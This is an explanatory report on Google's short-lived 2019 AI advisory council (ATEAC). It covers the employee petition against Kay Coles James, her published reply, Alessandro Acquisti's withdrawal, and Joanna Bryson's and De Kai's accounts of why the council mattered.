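# Resignation and public statements by members of Google's 2019 AI advisory council (ATEAC)

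## The council, the protest against Kay Coles James, and her reply

On 26 March 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), a panel of eight outsiders chosen to advise it on the ethics of artificial intelligence. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met or produced any advice. In those nine days, one member withdrew, and more than two thousand employees signed an open letter asking Google to remove Kay Coles James, another member and the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Several members explained publicly why they would or would not serve, responding both to the job Google had offered them and to the protest against James.

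### What Google announced

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone images. Kowitt (2019), in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with 'Anti-LGBTQ' Views Off A.I. Council*, traced the council's formation partly to that protest. Google said it would not renew the contract, and in June 2018 it published its AI Principles, a charter for how it would develop and use AI. In the charter, Google promised to be socially beneficial and to avoid "creating or reinforcing unfair bias", according to Common Dreams' *Google Urged to Boot 'Anti-LGBTQ and Anti-Immigrant' Right-Winger...* (2019). Google also ruled out technologies likely to cause harm and any whose purpose violated widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

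Google already had internal bodies to apply the charter, and ATEAC would add an outside view. 9to5Google (2019) described a "responsible innovation team" that made the first assessments, a group of senior experts from Google's parent company Alphabet, and a council of senior executives. The experts and executives took the hardest cases.

Kent Walker, then Google's senior vice president for global affairs, presented the council at a technology conference in San Francisco and in a blog post, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). He asked it to consider the most complex challenges that arose under the AI Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning (whether systems that learn from data treat some groups of people worse than others). Members would serve through 2019, meet four times starting in April, and speak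 for themselves rather than their institutions. Google planned to publish a report on the discussions, and The Japan Times (2019) said it would appear at the end of the year. Walker told the conference that he wanted to see what agenda the members would set.

The council could only advise. It had no veto, as Bloomberg's *Google AI Ethics Council Is Falling Apart After a Week* pointed out, and Google could ignore its advice. Bryson (2019), in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*, recalled that Google planned to have members spend a whole day at the first meeting "stress testing" a facial recognition policy it had drafted internally. She estimated that this was at least a quarter of all the time Google expected from them. The members would have reviewed a real policy on an important subject, but Google would have decided what to do with their comments.

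The eight members were:

- Alessandro Acquisti, a behavioural economist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies privacy
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in South Africa
- Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath with a long record in AI ethics
- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
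- De Kai, a researcher in machine translation at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at the University of Oxford who works on digital ethics
- Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of the drone company Trumbull and a former US Air Force engineer
- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation and a former official under both Presidents Bush

Google's announcement did not explain how it had chosen the council's members. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, thought this was a large part of the problem. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, which included the views of a dozen specialists, she suggested that the public discussion might have gone differently if Google had given its criteria and its reasons for wanting a board. According to Bryson, Google told her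 that it wanted people who knew things the company did not, came from across broad spectrums, would say bluntly what they thought, and could listen and change their minds. But Bryson published that list on 9 April, five days after the council had ended. During the dispute, the public had only the members' biographies to judge by. James's biography, which Google (2019) circulated, covered her posts in local, state and federal government and her service on boards, and included no work on technology.

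### From announcement to dissolution

Google announced the council on Tuesday 26 March, though the protesters later dated the announcement to the 27th. On Saturday 30 March Acquisti wrote on Twitter that he would not serve. On Monday 1 April a group of employees calling themselves Googlers Against Transphobia published their open letter on the website Medium, and by the evening it was national news. On Thursday 4 April Google told the news site Vox that it was ending the council, and Piper (2019) broke the news in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*.

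Accounts give different totals for the petition. Bloomberg reported more than 500 staff signatures by late Monday morning. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019) counted 855 employees and 143 other people at 5:30 that afternoon, US Eastern time. Silicon Republic's *Staff protest anti-LGBTQ member of Google's AI ethics council* (2019) put the number of employees above 1,000 on 2 April. When the council closed on 4 April, the organisers claimed over 2,300 Googlers and over 300 outside supporters in a tweet reproduced by Common Dreams (2019), whose article gave its own figure of nearly 2,500 employees. A later copy of the letter, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019), is credited to "2,476 Googlers".

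James, writing after the dissolution, cited more than 2,500 signatures. Her Heritage colleague Mike Gonzalez cited some 2,500 people, not all of them at Google (Gonzalez (2019), in *Heritage Foundation President Unfairly Targeted by Google*). The counts differ mainly by date and by whether they include outsiders. About 2,300 employees had signed by the day of the dissolution, and just under 2,500 appear in the final copy. Outside supporters bring the total to between 2,600 and 2,800, so Gonzalez's figure is probably a little low.

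Google explained the closure in a three-sentence note, which it also placed at the top of Walker's blog post. The company wrote that it had become clear that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted", and that it would go "back to the drawing board" and find different ways of getting outside opinions. Google did not mention James, the petition or Acquisti in the note, and did not say whether it thought the protesters' objections were valid. Their letter had asked Google to remove James, not to close the council. Google closed it without removing or defending her. The organisers then saw the closure as a victory for their protest, while James saw it as a surrender to them.

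### The case against James

The letter, which Gizmodo Australia reprinted in full, is short, and its argument runs in four steps.

The letter begins with James's record. The employees called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" and wrote that her record spoke for itself. Their evidence was a handful of her tweets, three by Gonzalez's count. In one she opposed the Equality Act, a bill to prohibit discrimination based on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity. Gay City News' *Google Employees Slam Heritage Foundation Prez's New Role* quoted her claim that the bill would "open every female bathroom and sports team to biological males". The employees also cited a tweet about powerful nations pushing "the radical redefining of sex". The letter gives no example to support calling her anti-immigrant, although the Heritage Foundation did take a hard line on immigration under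 James.

The employees next argued that by appointing James, Google "elevates and endorses her views" and implies that hers is a valid perspective to bring into its decisions. Taken literally, this is too strong, since a company can seek advice from someone without agreeing with them, and James would have been one of eight members on a body with no veto. A more defensible objection is that a seat would give her standing. An employee wrote on an internal message board that James did not deserve "a Google-legitimized platform". If the council's main role was going to be providing legitimacy, then who sat on it mattered even though it had no power to decide anything.

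In the third step of their argument, the employees connected James's views on trans people and immigrants directly to the council's work. The harms of AI, they wrote, "are not evenly distributed" and follow older patterns of discrimination. They gave examples of systems that do not recognise trans people, do not "hear" more feminine voices or do not "see" women of colour, and of tools that help police to watch people or officials to profile immigrants. Fairness in machine learning was one of the two subjects Walker had named for the council. One of the letter's drafters told MIT Technology Review anonymously that the failures of AI fall on the same groups that Heritage's policies were "already aiming to harm".

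Walker had promised "diverse perspectives", and according to the letter the person at Google who took credit for the appointment defended it as "diversity of thought". The employees called this a weaponisation of the language of diversity. Their reasoning is compressed, but it follows from their previous point. If diversity on such a council is meant to bring in what the company cannot see, then the missing knowledge belongs to the people the systems fail, and a member who opposes legal protection for some of those people does not supply it. The employees asked instead for "representatives from vulnerable communities at the center of decision-making". The outside signatories included several researchers known for their work on this kind of harm, among them Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, and Safiya Umoja Noble of the University of California, Los Angeles.

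The employees also suspected a political motive, writing that Google was valuing "proximity to power" over the people its products might hurt. Some circumstantial evidence supported this. Conservative politicians were accusing Google of bias at the time, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met President Trump around the time of the announcement. Bryson tweeted that Google had told her it needed diversity "to be convincing to society broadly", and gave the Republican Party as her example. Whether that counts against appointing James depends on what one thinks the council was for, since a company whose products reach nearly everyone has some reason to want advice that half the country might trust.

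Gonzalez argued that James's views were ordinary conservative ones, shared by the executive branch, a majority of the Senate and most state legislatures. The anonymous drafter had denied that the objection was to conservatism itself, saying that James was more than a conservative voice and was "a reactionary who denies trans people exist". If her positions are extreme, Google could have found another conservative. But if they are close to the mainstream of her party, as Gonzalez maintained, a rule that excludes her also excludes most of the people who could have represented that party, and the protesters would have to defend that result openly. The letter does not address this question.

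In a smaller protest, some AI experts and activists asked Google to drop Dyan Gibbens too. Her company, Trumbull, built autonomous systems for customers that included the defence industry, and Bloomberg reported that she and her co-founders had earlier worked on US military drones. Google had published its AI Principles less than a year before, in response to the Maven protest, and they saw her appointment as reopening a dispute they thought they had won. They objected to her line of business rather than, as with James, to things she had said and advocated. The employees' letter lists automated weapons among the harms of AI but does not mention Gibbens.

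### James's reply

James replied in a *Washington Post* article, *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (James, 2019), which the Heritage Foundation reposted on 11 April. She wrote that she had accepted the invitation because she wanted to contribute as a conservative leader and test her thinking against people who might disagree with her. Heritage depended on Google search and YouTube to reach its audience, and reports that Google suppressed conservative voices worried her, so the invitation reassured her that the company meant to treat a wide range of viewpoints fairly. Bloomberg had noted a few days earlier that there was no proof of such suppression. Still, political bias in search results is a kind of fairness question, and James's concern about it is the closest she comes in the article to saying what she would have raised on the council.

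James's main charge is that Google "has given in to the mentality of a rage mob". She wrote that employees had responded to her appointment with name-calling and character assassination because they did not want a conservative voice advising the company. She compared their hostility to what she faced in 1961, when she was twelve and one of two dozen black children who integrated a white junior high school in Richmond, Virginia. White pupils there stuck her with pins and pushed her down the stairs. She also warned that Google could hardly expect conservatives to defend it against hostile regulation after this. Some of the language on Google's internal boards was harsh, but the conduct James describes at Google itself is limited to insults and a petition. The mobs that "heckle and threaten" elsewhere in her article are part of a wider complaint about American public life.

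She also argued that the closure had denied her colleagues the chance to question her about what they might see as a contradiction between her policy views and her "absolute unconditional acceptance of every member of the human family". They might not have agreed with her, she wrote, but they would have understood her better, and she them. She had a point, since Bryson and Floridi had both been prepared to sit on the council with her, and at least some of that conversation would probably have taken place. But it would have been among eight people, four times in a year, without the employees who had raised the objection. James could still have explained the apparent contradiction to the public in her national newspaper article, but she wrote mostly about incivility.

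In her article, James responds to two of the letter's points. She answers the accusation of bigotry with her own history and her statement of acceptance. This addresses her motives but not the employees' complaint about her positions, which cited her opposition to the Equality Act. A person can oppose the act without bearing ill will towards anyone. She also defends "diversity of thought", which the letter had attacked, arguing that a pluralist society needs people of different faiths and opinions to argue with one another, and that this leads to better policy. She used "diversity" to mean the range of opinion in the country, while the employees used it to mean the presence of people whom the technology harms.

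James did not address the other criticisms in her article, which contained nothing about trans people, the Equality Act, her tweets or immigration policy. Her list of the names critics had called her included "anti-immigrant" and "anti-LGBTQ" but omitted "anti-trans", which the employees had put first. Gonzalez was blunter, writing that James "is none of those things". He invited readers to look at the tweets and Heritage's papers but did not discuss their contents. Neither of them responded to the argument about the uneven harms of AI, which was the employees' reason for thinking that her views disqualified her from this council in particular.

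Google does not appear to have created a successor council. Its responsibility report describes drawing on "external domain expertise" (Google, 2025). According to *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026), in August 2026 the company was moving an internal responsibility team of roughly 90 people into its global affairs organisation, closer to its lobbying and policy work. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reported that in February 2025 the company had cut the passage in its AI Principles on applications it would not pursue, including weapons. The revised text instead promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (quoted in Jersey Evening Post, 2025).

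## Alessandro Acquisti's withdrawal and the members who said little

Alessandro Acquisti, the only one of the eight members who withdrew before Google closed the council, did so in two tweets. He studies the economics of privacy, which covers what people gain and lose by disclosing personal information and how they decide whether to do so. In the biography it circulated, Google described him as a pioneer in research on disclosure in online social networks. It also mentioned his use of behavioural economics, which examines how people's actual decisions depart from strictly rational ones, and the laboratory for privacy experiments he directed at Carnegie Mellon. He was an obvious choice for a council that was going to discuss facial recognition.

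### What Acquisti wrote

On Saturday 30 March 2019, four days after the announcement, Acquisti wrote on Twitter that he had "declined the invitation to the ATEAC council". His only stated reason was that, though he was devoted to research on "key ethical issues of fairness, rights & inclusion in AI", he did not believe the council was "the right forum" for him to do that work. He thanked Google in a second tweet. A few days later, Giacomo, a contributor to the mailing list of the Nexa Center, an internet research centre in Turin, copied out the first tweet in full.

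Kowitt dated the statement to Sunday, but MIT Technology Review and The Japan Times, which carried Bloomberg's report, dated it to Saturday. The tweet's identification number, which encodes the time of posting, corresponds to shortly after five on Saturday afternoon, US Eastern time.

Much of the press called this a resignation. Vox wrote that Acquisti "resigned", in a passage Common Dreams reproduced. In *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, O'Brien and Lerman wrote for the Associated Press that a member had "quit", and elsewhere in the article that Acquisti was declining the invitation. A person resigns from a position already held, but Acquisti described himself as turning down an offer. The word "resignation" is still understandable, because Google had presented him to the public as a member on 26 March and still listed him on 31 March, the day after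 his tweets. Biometric Update reported both facts in *Google cancels AI ethics council plans following controversy*, writing that Google announced him as a member and he declined.

Acquisti may have accepted, changed his mind and chosen a gentler word for it, or Google may have published his name before he had given a firm answer. Neither he nor Google seems to have said publicly which happened, and the answer affects how to read his tweet. If he had accepted, something probably changed his mind by 30 March, and the obvious possible reasons are the names of the other members and the public reaction to them. The Register (2019) reported that Luciano Floridi had not known in advance who else would be on the panel. If Acquisti had not known either, he first learned on 26 March that he would be serving with James. If he had never accepted, he could have had his reason for declining since Google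 first approached him.

### Protest against James, or doubt about the council

Acquisti did not name James or any other member. He did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment and declined to say more to Kowitt or the Associated Press.

The idea that Acquisti left in protest came largely from the employees who wrote the petition. They wrote, in the text Gizmodo Australia reprinted, that a professor appointed to the council had "already resigned in the wake of the controversy". Strictly, that phrase gives only the order of events, but in a letter demanding James's removal, most readers would take it to mean that the controversy caused the resignation. DevClass was more careful, noting that Acquisti had given no further reason and that a group of Google's own staff had linked his resignation to the controversy.

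The dates are consistent with Acquisti having withdrawn in protest, though he cannot have been responding to the petition, which came out two days after his tweets. Criticism of James had begun on the day of the announcement. Packt Hub collected tweets from 26 March. In one, a user asked what Google hoped to get from an adviser "who hates trans people, foreigners, and the environment". In another, the computer scientist Eerke Boiten went through the members one by one, calling Acquisti a "privacy star" and James "a think tank bigot". Boiten tagged Acquisti's account, so Acquisti had a good chance of seeing that other academics were judging the council by its membership.

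His choice of words is also weak evidence that the argument over James influenced his withdrawal. His field is privacy, but he wrote about fairness, rights and inclusion, which were the subjects of that argument. However, people use those words constantly in AI ethics, and Google had put fairness on the council's agenda.

Acquisti may instead have doubted whether a company's advisory council was a good place for this work at all, as others did. Ben Wagner, a researcher at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, told O'Brien and Lerman that ethics requires more than a board "without an institutional framework to provide for accountability". He called such efforts "ethics-washing", a show of ethics that helps a company avoid regulation. Liz O'Sullivan, who had left the AI company Clarifai over its work on Project Maven, thought companies that set up bodies with no authority to restrain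 them seemed to be doing it for publicity. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, disagreed. He called the companies' efforts "a positive step rather than a fig leaf", though he thought the real test would be what they did with the advice.

To Giacomo, Acquisti's tweet seemed to imply that Google was the wrong place to talk about the ethics of computing. Giacomo agreed, and regretted that legitimate concerns about the members' backgrounds were overshadowing this objection. Acquisti's word "forum" fits that reading, since it refers to a setting rather than a person. But his statement was much narrower. He said that this council was not the right forum for him, without saying that it was wrong for the other seven members or that companies should not have such councils.

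The timing also makes it less likely that Acquisti withdrew because Google had created the council, would choose its members and could ignore its advice. He could have known most of this when the company invited him, and someone who objected on those grounds would normally have refused before the announcement. The objection would explain a withdrawal four days afterwards only if he had been slow to decide or Google had listed him too early.

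He could also have had both reasons. A researcher committed to work on inclusion might have thought the council the wrong forum for it because James was a member. The timing makes it somewhat likely that the council's membership influenced his decision, but his words do not establish it. When reporters contacted him, he could easily have endorsed the campaign against James, but he did not. Perhaps he disagreed with the petition or only wanted to stay out of a public quarrel. He does not appear to have explained his decision since, in English or Italian.

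Acquisti's withdrawal made it harder for the other members to stay on without comment. According to Vox, as quoted in Common Dreams, they were "swamped with demands that they justify their decision to remain".

### How many members left

Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019) attributed the closure partly to "high-profile resignations from the board". The plural is a mistake. O'Brien and Lerman counted one departure among the eight members, as did Agence France-Presse in *Google scraps artificial intelligence ethics board*, published by the South China Morning Post.

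The error may have come from Floridi's statement, which Boing Boing quoted at length. He called James's appointment a grave error, hoped that she would resign and asked what he ought to do if she did not. The Register noted that he "stopped short of resigning", though a reader could easily mistake the statement for a resignation. Bryson publicly defended her decision to stay, and James did not step down. No contemporary report says that Bah, Burns, De Kai or Gibbens left. The council therefore still had seven of its eight announced members when Google closed it.

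With only one resignation, the pressure on Google came mainly from its own employees and their outside supporters. Had several members resigned, the closure would have looked like Google's acknowledgement that its advisers had already abandoned the project. The seven who remained did not necessarily approve of the council's composition, and Floridi plainly did not. Anyone who wanted to think the matter over after the petition, or to raise it privately with Google first, had only three days before the council closed.

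### Bah, Burns and Gibbens

Bubacarr Bah, William Burns and Dyan Gibbens seem to have made no public statement about the dispute, then or later. The remaining sources are mostly the biographies Google published, which help explain why it invited them but don't indicate their views on James or the protest.

Bah specialised in the mathematics of data science and also taught at Stellenbosch University. He had been a schoolteacher in The Gambia before studying in Britain. Boiten observed in the tweet about the council's members that Bah had not worked on ethics. Google's biography of Bah mentions no such work either, though a council on fairness in machine learning also needed people who understood the mathematics.

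Burns had spent thirty-three years as an American diplomat, including three as ambassador to Russia. He had no evident background in AI, and Google presumably wanted him for his experience with governments and international affairs.

Gibbens had more reason than Bah or Burns to reply in public, because some of the critics wanted her off the council as well. She could have cited the Autonome Foundation, which, according to Google's biography, she had founded in 2018 to work on "human-centered AI, digital ethics, and STEM" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Neither she nor Google seems to have used the foundation to defend her appointment. The biography also included her earlier work managing engineering and logistics for Air Force One and for the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, which her critics would have counted against her.

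The public record does not show why Burns, Gibbens and Bah stayed silent, and none of them can be placed on either side of the dispute about James. Burns may have wanted to protect the reputation for political neutrality of the institution he ran, and Gibbens, who had customers in defence, may have wanted to avoid upsetting them. Bah, a mathematician, had suddenly become part of an American political argument and may have wanted to stay out of it. All three may equally have thought that a council that had never met did not merit a statement.

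### De Kai

De Kai, a machine translation researcher from Hong Kong, spoke to the press during the council's nine days, but about AI in general. The South China Morning Post interview, *People need to wake up to dangers of AI*, introduced him as one of Google's eight advisers. He called AI "the single most disruptive force that humanity has ever encountered" and complained that public discussion of it was too incremental. He warned that people would soon be able to produce fleets of armed drones easily, and he thought it wishful to imagine controlling the technology as governments control uranium. He thought the priority was to change human culture. He also blamed schools and universities for separating the sciences from the humanities, so that engineers did not think about the human consequences of what they built.

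The newspaper reported no comment from him on James, Acquisti or Gibbens. He gave at least part of the interview on Monday 1 April, and TechNode's *People need to wake up to dangers of AI* (2019) summarised it two days later. The employees published their petition on Monday morning in the United States, when it was evening or night in Hong Kong, so he had probably finished talking before it appeared. He could already have seen Acquisti's tweets and the early criticism of James, but the reporter may not have asked about them.

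On 12 June 2019 De Kai appeared with Bryson at CogX, a technology festival in London, in a discussion hosted by the writer Azeem Azhar. The organisers advertised the recording, CognitionX's *Governance and Accountability in an AI World* (2019), partly as "the inside story on the dissolution" of the council. The programme notes for Azhar's podcast, Exponential View's *Governance in the Age of AI*, list broader subjects, including why fixed rules fail to protect people from technology's unintended consequences, how dialogue between cultures might establish common values, and what part the large technology companies should play in regulating their own industry. Neither description attributes a view of James's appointment to him. His festival biography, CogX's *De Kai*, includes his selection for the council among his credentials, so he evidently did not mind the association with Google.

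De Kai gave his fullest account almost six years after the closure, in *Raising AI* (2025), a book about how people's behaviour shapes the AI systems that learn from it. He opened the preface with the council. Google had appointed him "at zero salary", he wrote, and he had agreed to serve because his work on AI ethics dealt with misinformation and polarisation. He thought the same forces had destroyed the council. In his account, fear had dominated the argument "from all sides": employees feared losing their values of diversity, conservatives feared the erosion of traditional ways of life, and LGBTQ+ people feared for their families and safety. He wrote that social media run by AI had amplified all these fears.

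De Kai's example of misinformation was a BBC report that called the council an independent oversight board. He objected that the council had never had oversight power, which belonged to the three internal bodies Google had spent six months setting up, and that a group created by Google "obviously wasn't 'independent'". The members' job was to bring voices from outside the company's "California culture bubble" to those internal bodies, so that Google could better foresee the unintended consequences of its decisions. De Kai did not think the council's dependence on Google made it useless. If Acquisti objected to company councils in principle, he disagreed with De Kai on this point.

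De Kai was right about the council's powers, but the BBC's mistake does little to explain the protest, because the employees had described the council correctly. In their letter, which Gizmodo Australia reproduced, they wrote that its task was "informing the company's decisions", and in a passage DevClass quoted they called James's place an "advisory position". They objected to her giving that advice because of tweets she had really written. De Kai himself mentioned one of them, about transgender people's use of restrooms. Social media may well have spread the anger faster and made it harsher, but he offers no evidence in his preface that misinformation caused it.

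De Kai did not say whether Google should have appointed James, whom he identified only as the African American president of a right-wing think tank. His argument for listening to people outside one's own "culture bubble" gives some support to including a conservative, but it applies equally to the trans people and immigrants whom the employees wanted Google to consult. He listed the fears of LGBTQ+ communities alongside those of conservatives, but did not suggest how Google should have chosen among all the people outside the bubble for a council of eight.

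## Joanna Bryson's defence of serving

Joanna Bryson defended her place on the council from the day Google announced it and was still adding to her account in 2024. According to the biography Google circulated, she had worked on AI ethics on and off since 1996 and had helped write the British research councils' Principles of Robotics. Google appointed her in December 2018, three months before announcing the council. In a statement for the University of Bath, she said she was honoured but "also concerned about the challenges". She joined even though she considered the concentration of wealth, data and talent in the technology giants, Google among them, one of the great problems of AI ethics.

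### The tweet about another member

On 26 March someone on Twitter asked Bryson about James, and she answered, "Believe it or not, I know worse about one of the other people." Know Your Meme's *Advanced Technology External Advisory Council* (2019) records the date of the thread and its later deletion.

Some of the press took the remark as a warning. ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* said she had "raised alarms", and Android Authority's *Google's week-old AI ethics group is already a hot mess* inferred that another member might have "a questionable ethics record".

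The question Bryson was answering suggests a milder reading of her tweet. In a Vox article of 3 April, which Currier (2019) excerpted, Piper reported that someone had asked Bryson whether she was comfortable serving with James. Read as an answer to that question, the tweet means roughly that James was not the member who troubled her most, and that if she could serve with the other person, she could serve with James. A day later Piper described the tweet as Bryson "defending her decision not to resign". That is roughly right, although when Bryson posted it on 26 March, nobody had yet withdrawn and the employees had not written their petition.

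The remark was careless, even if she meant it as a shrug. She cast suspicion on six people without saying which of them she meant or what that person had done, and she gave the council's critics another reason to distrust Google's choices. Bryson does not seem to have identified the person or explained the remark since. She evidently did not think what she knew was disqualifying, because two weeks later she praised the council's membership.

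### Her reasons for staying

Critics also objected that Bryson was lending Google her reputation. In a tweet reproduced in The Register's *Google plonks right-wing think tanker and defence drone mogul on AI ethics* (2019), she replied that she shared the worry but thought that "what I know is more useful than my level of fame is validating". She wrote in another tweet that she doubted she could "secure anything against a $1T company". Her argument therefore depended on her name being worth little to Google, and she may have underestimated its worth. Few members of the public knew who she was, but Eerke Boiten called her "uncompromising" in his tweet about each of the members, and a reputation for independence among specialists is useful to a company that wants them to take its council seriously.

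Her second argument was that a council like this should include people of different politics. Bryson, who described herself as a liberal, told O'Brien and Lerman so before the closure. She had earlier tweeted Google's own reason, that it needed to convince society broadly, including Republicans. Jake Metcalf, who studies technology ethics at the research institute Data & Society, objected to this in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council, so we made one*. He thought Google had given "viewpoint diversity" more weight than what he called James's open hatred of trans people, and that this showed it had not considered what governing technology justly involves. Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation Witness wanted such bodies to work from international human rights law, which in his view would rule out anyone with a record of discrimination.

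Bryson did not dispute James's record. On 5 April, in a tweet quoted in The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council amid complaints*, she wrote that a person could agree "it's wrong to promote agendas of hate" and still think it "at least slightly possible" that the appointment was the "least worst option" for gaining global influence on something important. This concedes a good deal to the petition. She and the employees disagreed mainly about whether the influence justified appointing James, and she argued very tentatively that it might. She did not explain why Google needed James in particular. Another prominent conservative, without the tweets about trans people, might have provided the same influence and been less objectionable.

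Earlier that week Bryson had told The Register that "bullying and shunning" would not solve the problem. She said she would have tried to win James over if they had sat in the same meetings. She used the phrase again in the title of a blog post, *Bullying and shunning are problems, not solutions*. Floridi made a similar case for staying. "Bullying" is a harsh word for the employees' petition for Google to choose a different adviser, and "shunning" is closer to what it demanded. But "bullying" does fit some of the abuse James described.

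James later wrote that she had wanted to test her thinking against people who disagreed with her, so she would have been willing to listen to Bryson. But the employees' main objection was to James advising Google on fairness while she held her views, and she would have been doing that from the first meeting, whether or not Bryson eventually changed her mind.

### The face recognition review

Bryson made her fullest case in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*, a post published on 9 April. After the council closed, she had asked people at Google who they thought she was and what they thought she could have done. She wanted to find out how realistic their expectations had been, and so whether the closure was a loss, and she concluded that it was.

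Bryson's best evidence was the day-long "stress test" of a draft policy on face recognition planned for the first meeting. The people she spoke to at Google "seemed profoundly disturbed" by what the technology could do. Researchers had told her of similar worries about body posture, the sound of speech and laughter, the way someone uses a pen on a tablet, and written text, and she planned to ask whether Google's policy covered these too. If it dealt only with faces, the company could have followed it and still learned much the same things about people by other means. Google's staff may already have thought of this, but an outside reader can find this sort of gap quickly.

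The plan also partly answers a common criticism of the council. Piper argued that members could not understand everything Google was doing in four meetings a year, let alone give nuanced guidance on it. But members could have criticised one draft policy without understanding everything. Irina Raicu's version of the objection is harder to answer. She told MIT Technology Review that companies develop AI in quick cycles of release and revision, and that a body that met four times a year was unlikely to change the course of research or products. A good policy might still constrain many later products, but only if Google applied it without the council present.

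Bryson next turned to Google's four criteria for choosing members: outside knowledge, diversity, bluntness and a willingness to listen. On diversity, Google employees she knew had told her that none of the members was there to represent a particular class of people. That is hard to reconcile with Bryson's tweet of 26 March. If Google wanted James partly to convince Republicans, she was there to represent a group, at least in that group's eyes. Google may well have chosen members both for knowledge that would improve its decisions and for their ability to convince people, which would help it defend decisions it had already made. Critics suspected that the council was meant to defend Google's decisions, while Bryson's post describes only the aim of improving them.

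Bryson thought Google had assembled "exactly the advisory council they wanted". She admitted that when an email "finally revealed" the other members' names, she was busy and put off looking them up until just before a meeting. She spoke to the members she did not know, and asked people in their fields about them, only when the argument broke out on social media. Ellen Pao, who founded the diversity organisation Project Include, told MIT Technology Review that Google had made "a huge mistake" in not telling all the members whom they would be working with. She added that people should examine a group before committing to it, since they can often change its make-up just by asking. Bryson had pressed Google before about some of its associations, so the company might have listened if she had raised James's name in time.

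Bryson also objected to people calling ATEAC an ethics board. She wrote that it was an advisory council on advanced technology, and that its members did not all need to know about ethics, machine learning, policy, law or philosophy. Google wanted members who knew as many different things as possible and had lived different lives. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, took the opposite view in MIT Technology Review. He compared the council, which had one philosopher, to a council on AI law with one lawyer.

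Bryson was right about the name, and a panel testing a face recognition policy needs more than philosophers. But Google described the AI Principles as an ethical charter, and the council was to advise on difficult cases that arose under them. Lin wanted ethicists at the core of the panel, not as its only members, and Bryson's distinction does not show why one should have been enough. However, Lin's count of one is accurate only for philosophers, since Bryson and Floridi both worked on the ethics of AI.

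Bryson's boldest claim in the post is that everyone would be "less safe next month" than if the council had met, especially members of the disadvantaged communities "used as the reason to attack" it. For that to be true, the draft policy had to have a serious flaw, the members had to find it, and Google had to correct it quickly enough to protect people within weeks. Her question about posture and voice makes it believable that the members would have found a flaw, but she had no evidence for the other two conditions. Elsewhere in the post she was more cautious, writing that the members "might possibly" have reached a consensus and that "we'll never know". It is reasonable to think that a day of informed criticism would more likely have improved the policy than harmed it, but it does not follow that people were in more danger by May because the council never met.

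She also left out the employees' concern that giving James a seat would itself hurt the people Bryson wanted to protect. Joy Buolamwini, one of the petition's outside signatories, proposed another way of testing Google's work. She told MIT Technology Review that the company should pay communities to review its products during development, drawing on people who were "experts on their own lived experiences". Such a review could have covered the same face recognition policy.

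### Ethics-washing and the lack of power

Other critics would have objected to the council regardless of its members. Ben Wagner, who called such company efforts ethics-washing, told O'Brien and Lerman that they amounted to "a new form of self-regulation without calling it that by name". He wanted Google to adopt principles with binding commitments, along with external oversight and checkpoints. Liz O'Sullivan distrusted boards whose suggestions a company has no legal obligation to follow, and thought government regulation would be necessary even if companies kept setting up such boards.

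Several specialists consulted by MIT Technology Review agreed that the council had too little power. Gregory thought such a group must have the authority to reject projects. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, wanted real oversight authority and public accountability, without which outsiders cannot tell a "moral compass" from "another rubber stamp". Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University said that serving on an ethics board is no one's main job. She thought a board's occasional high-level conversations could offer some insight at best and might only provide cover, so she preferred to strengthen companies' opponents. The Register noted that Google's parent company had just disbanded the independent panel reviewing the health work of DeepMind, its AI laboratory, shortly after the panel urged DeepMind to clarify its relationship with Google.

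Bryson accepted that the council had no power over Google, and wrote that nobody had meant it to have executive control. But she denied that it was therefore just for show, telling O'Brien and Lerman, "I just don't think Google is that stupid." She cited liability, arguing that companies like Google and Microsoft need to be able to show themselves and the public that they did their best to build a product properly before releasing it. Taking advice was therefore "the thing they need to do" as well as the right thing.

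This argument is better than an appeal to Google's good intentions, but it only partly works. A company worried about liability has reason to find dangerous faults before its customers do, and not to ignore a written warning from its own advisers. It also has reason to collect evidence that it consulted people, which can help in a dispute even if the consultation changed nothing. Whether the incentive produces real advice or just a record of consultation depends on what the company must disclose. Google had promised only a report on the council's discussions. Piper suggested that a better board would make specific recommendations in public, and that Google would then have to say whether it had followed them and why. That would have partly met Richardson's objection without giving the council a veto.

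In her post, Bryson paraphrased Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, as saying that governments are important but that technology companies are the battlefield on which the war is being fought. She took this to mean that companies must obey the law when it comes but "can't just sit and wait" for it. She did not offer the council as a substitute for law, but thought that a powerless council could meanwhile improve a policy that Google would otherwise write alone. O'Sullivan could have agreed with most of what Bryson said about law, but suspected that companies set up such boards for the publicity.

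### The closure and her later remarks

Bryson criticised Google for the way it ended the council. She wrote on Twitter that she had been waiting to see whether the company "stuck to their guns" on a difficult decision or "fixed the decision". People had told her that it "would actually just bail", which she had found incredible. Business Insider reported that she told Forbes Google had "pulled the plug rather than defend themselves". When Business Insider asked Google about her criticism, a spokesman replied with the statement the company had already issued on ending the council.

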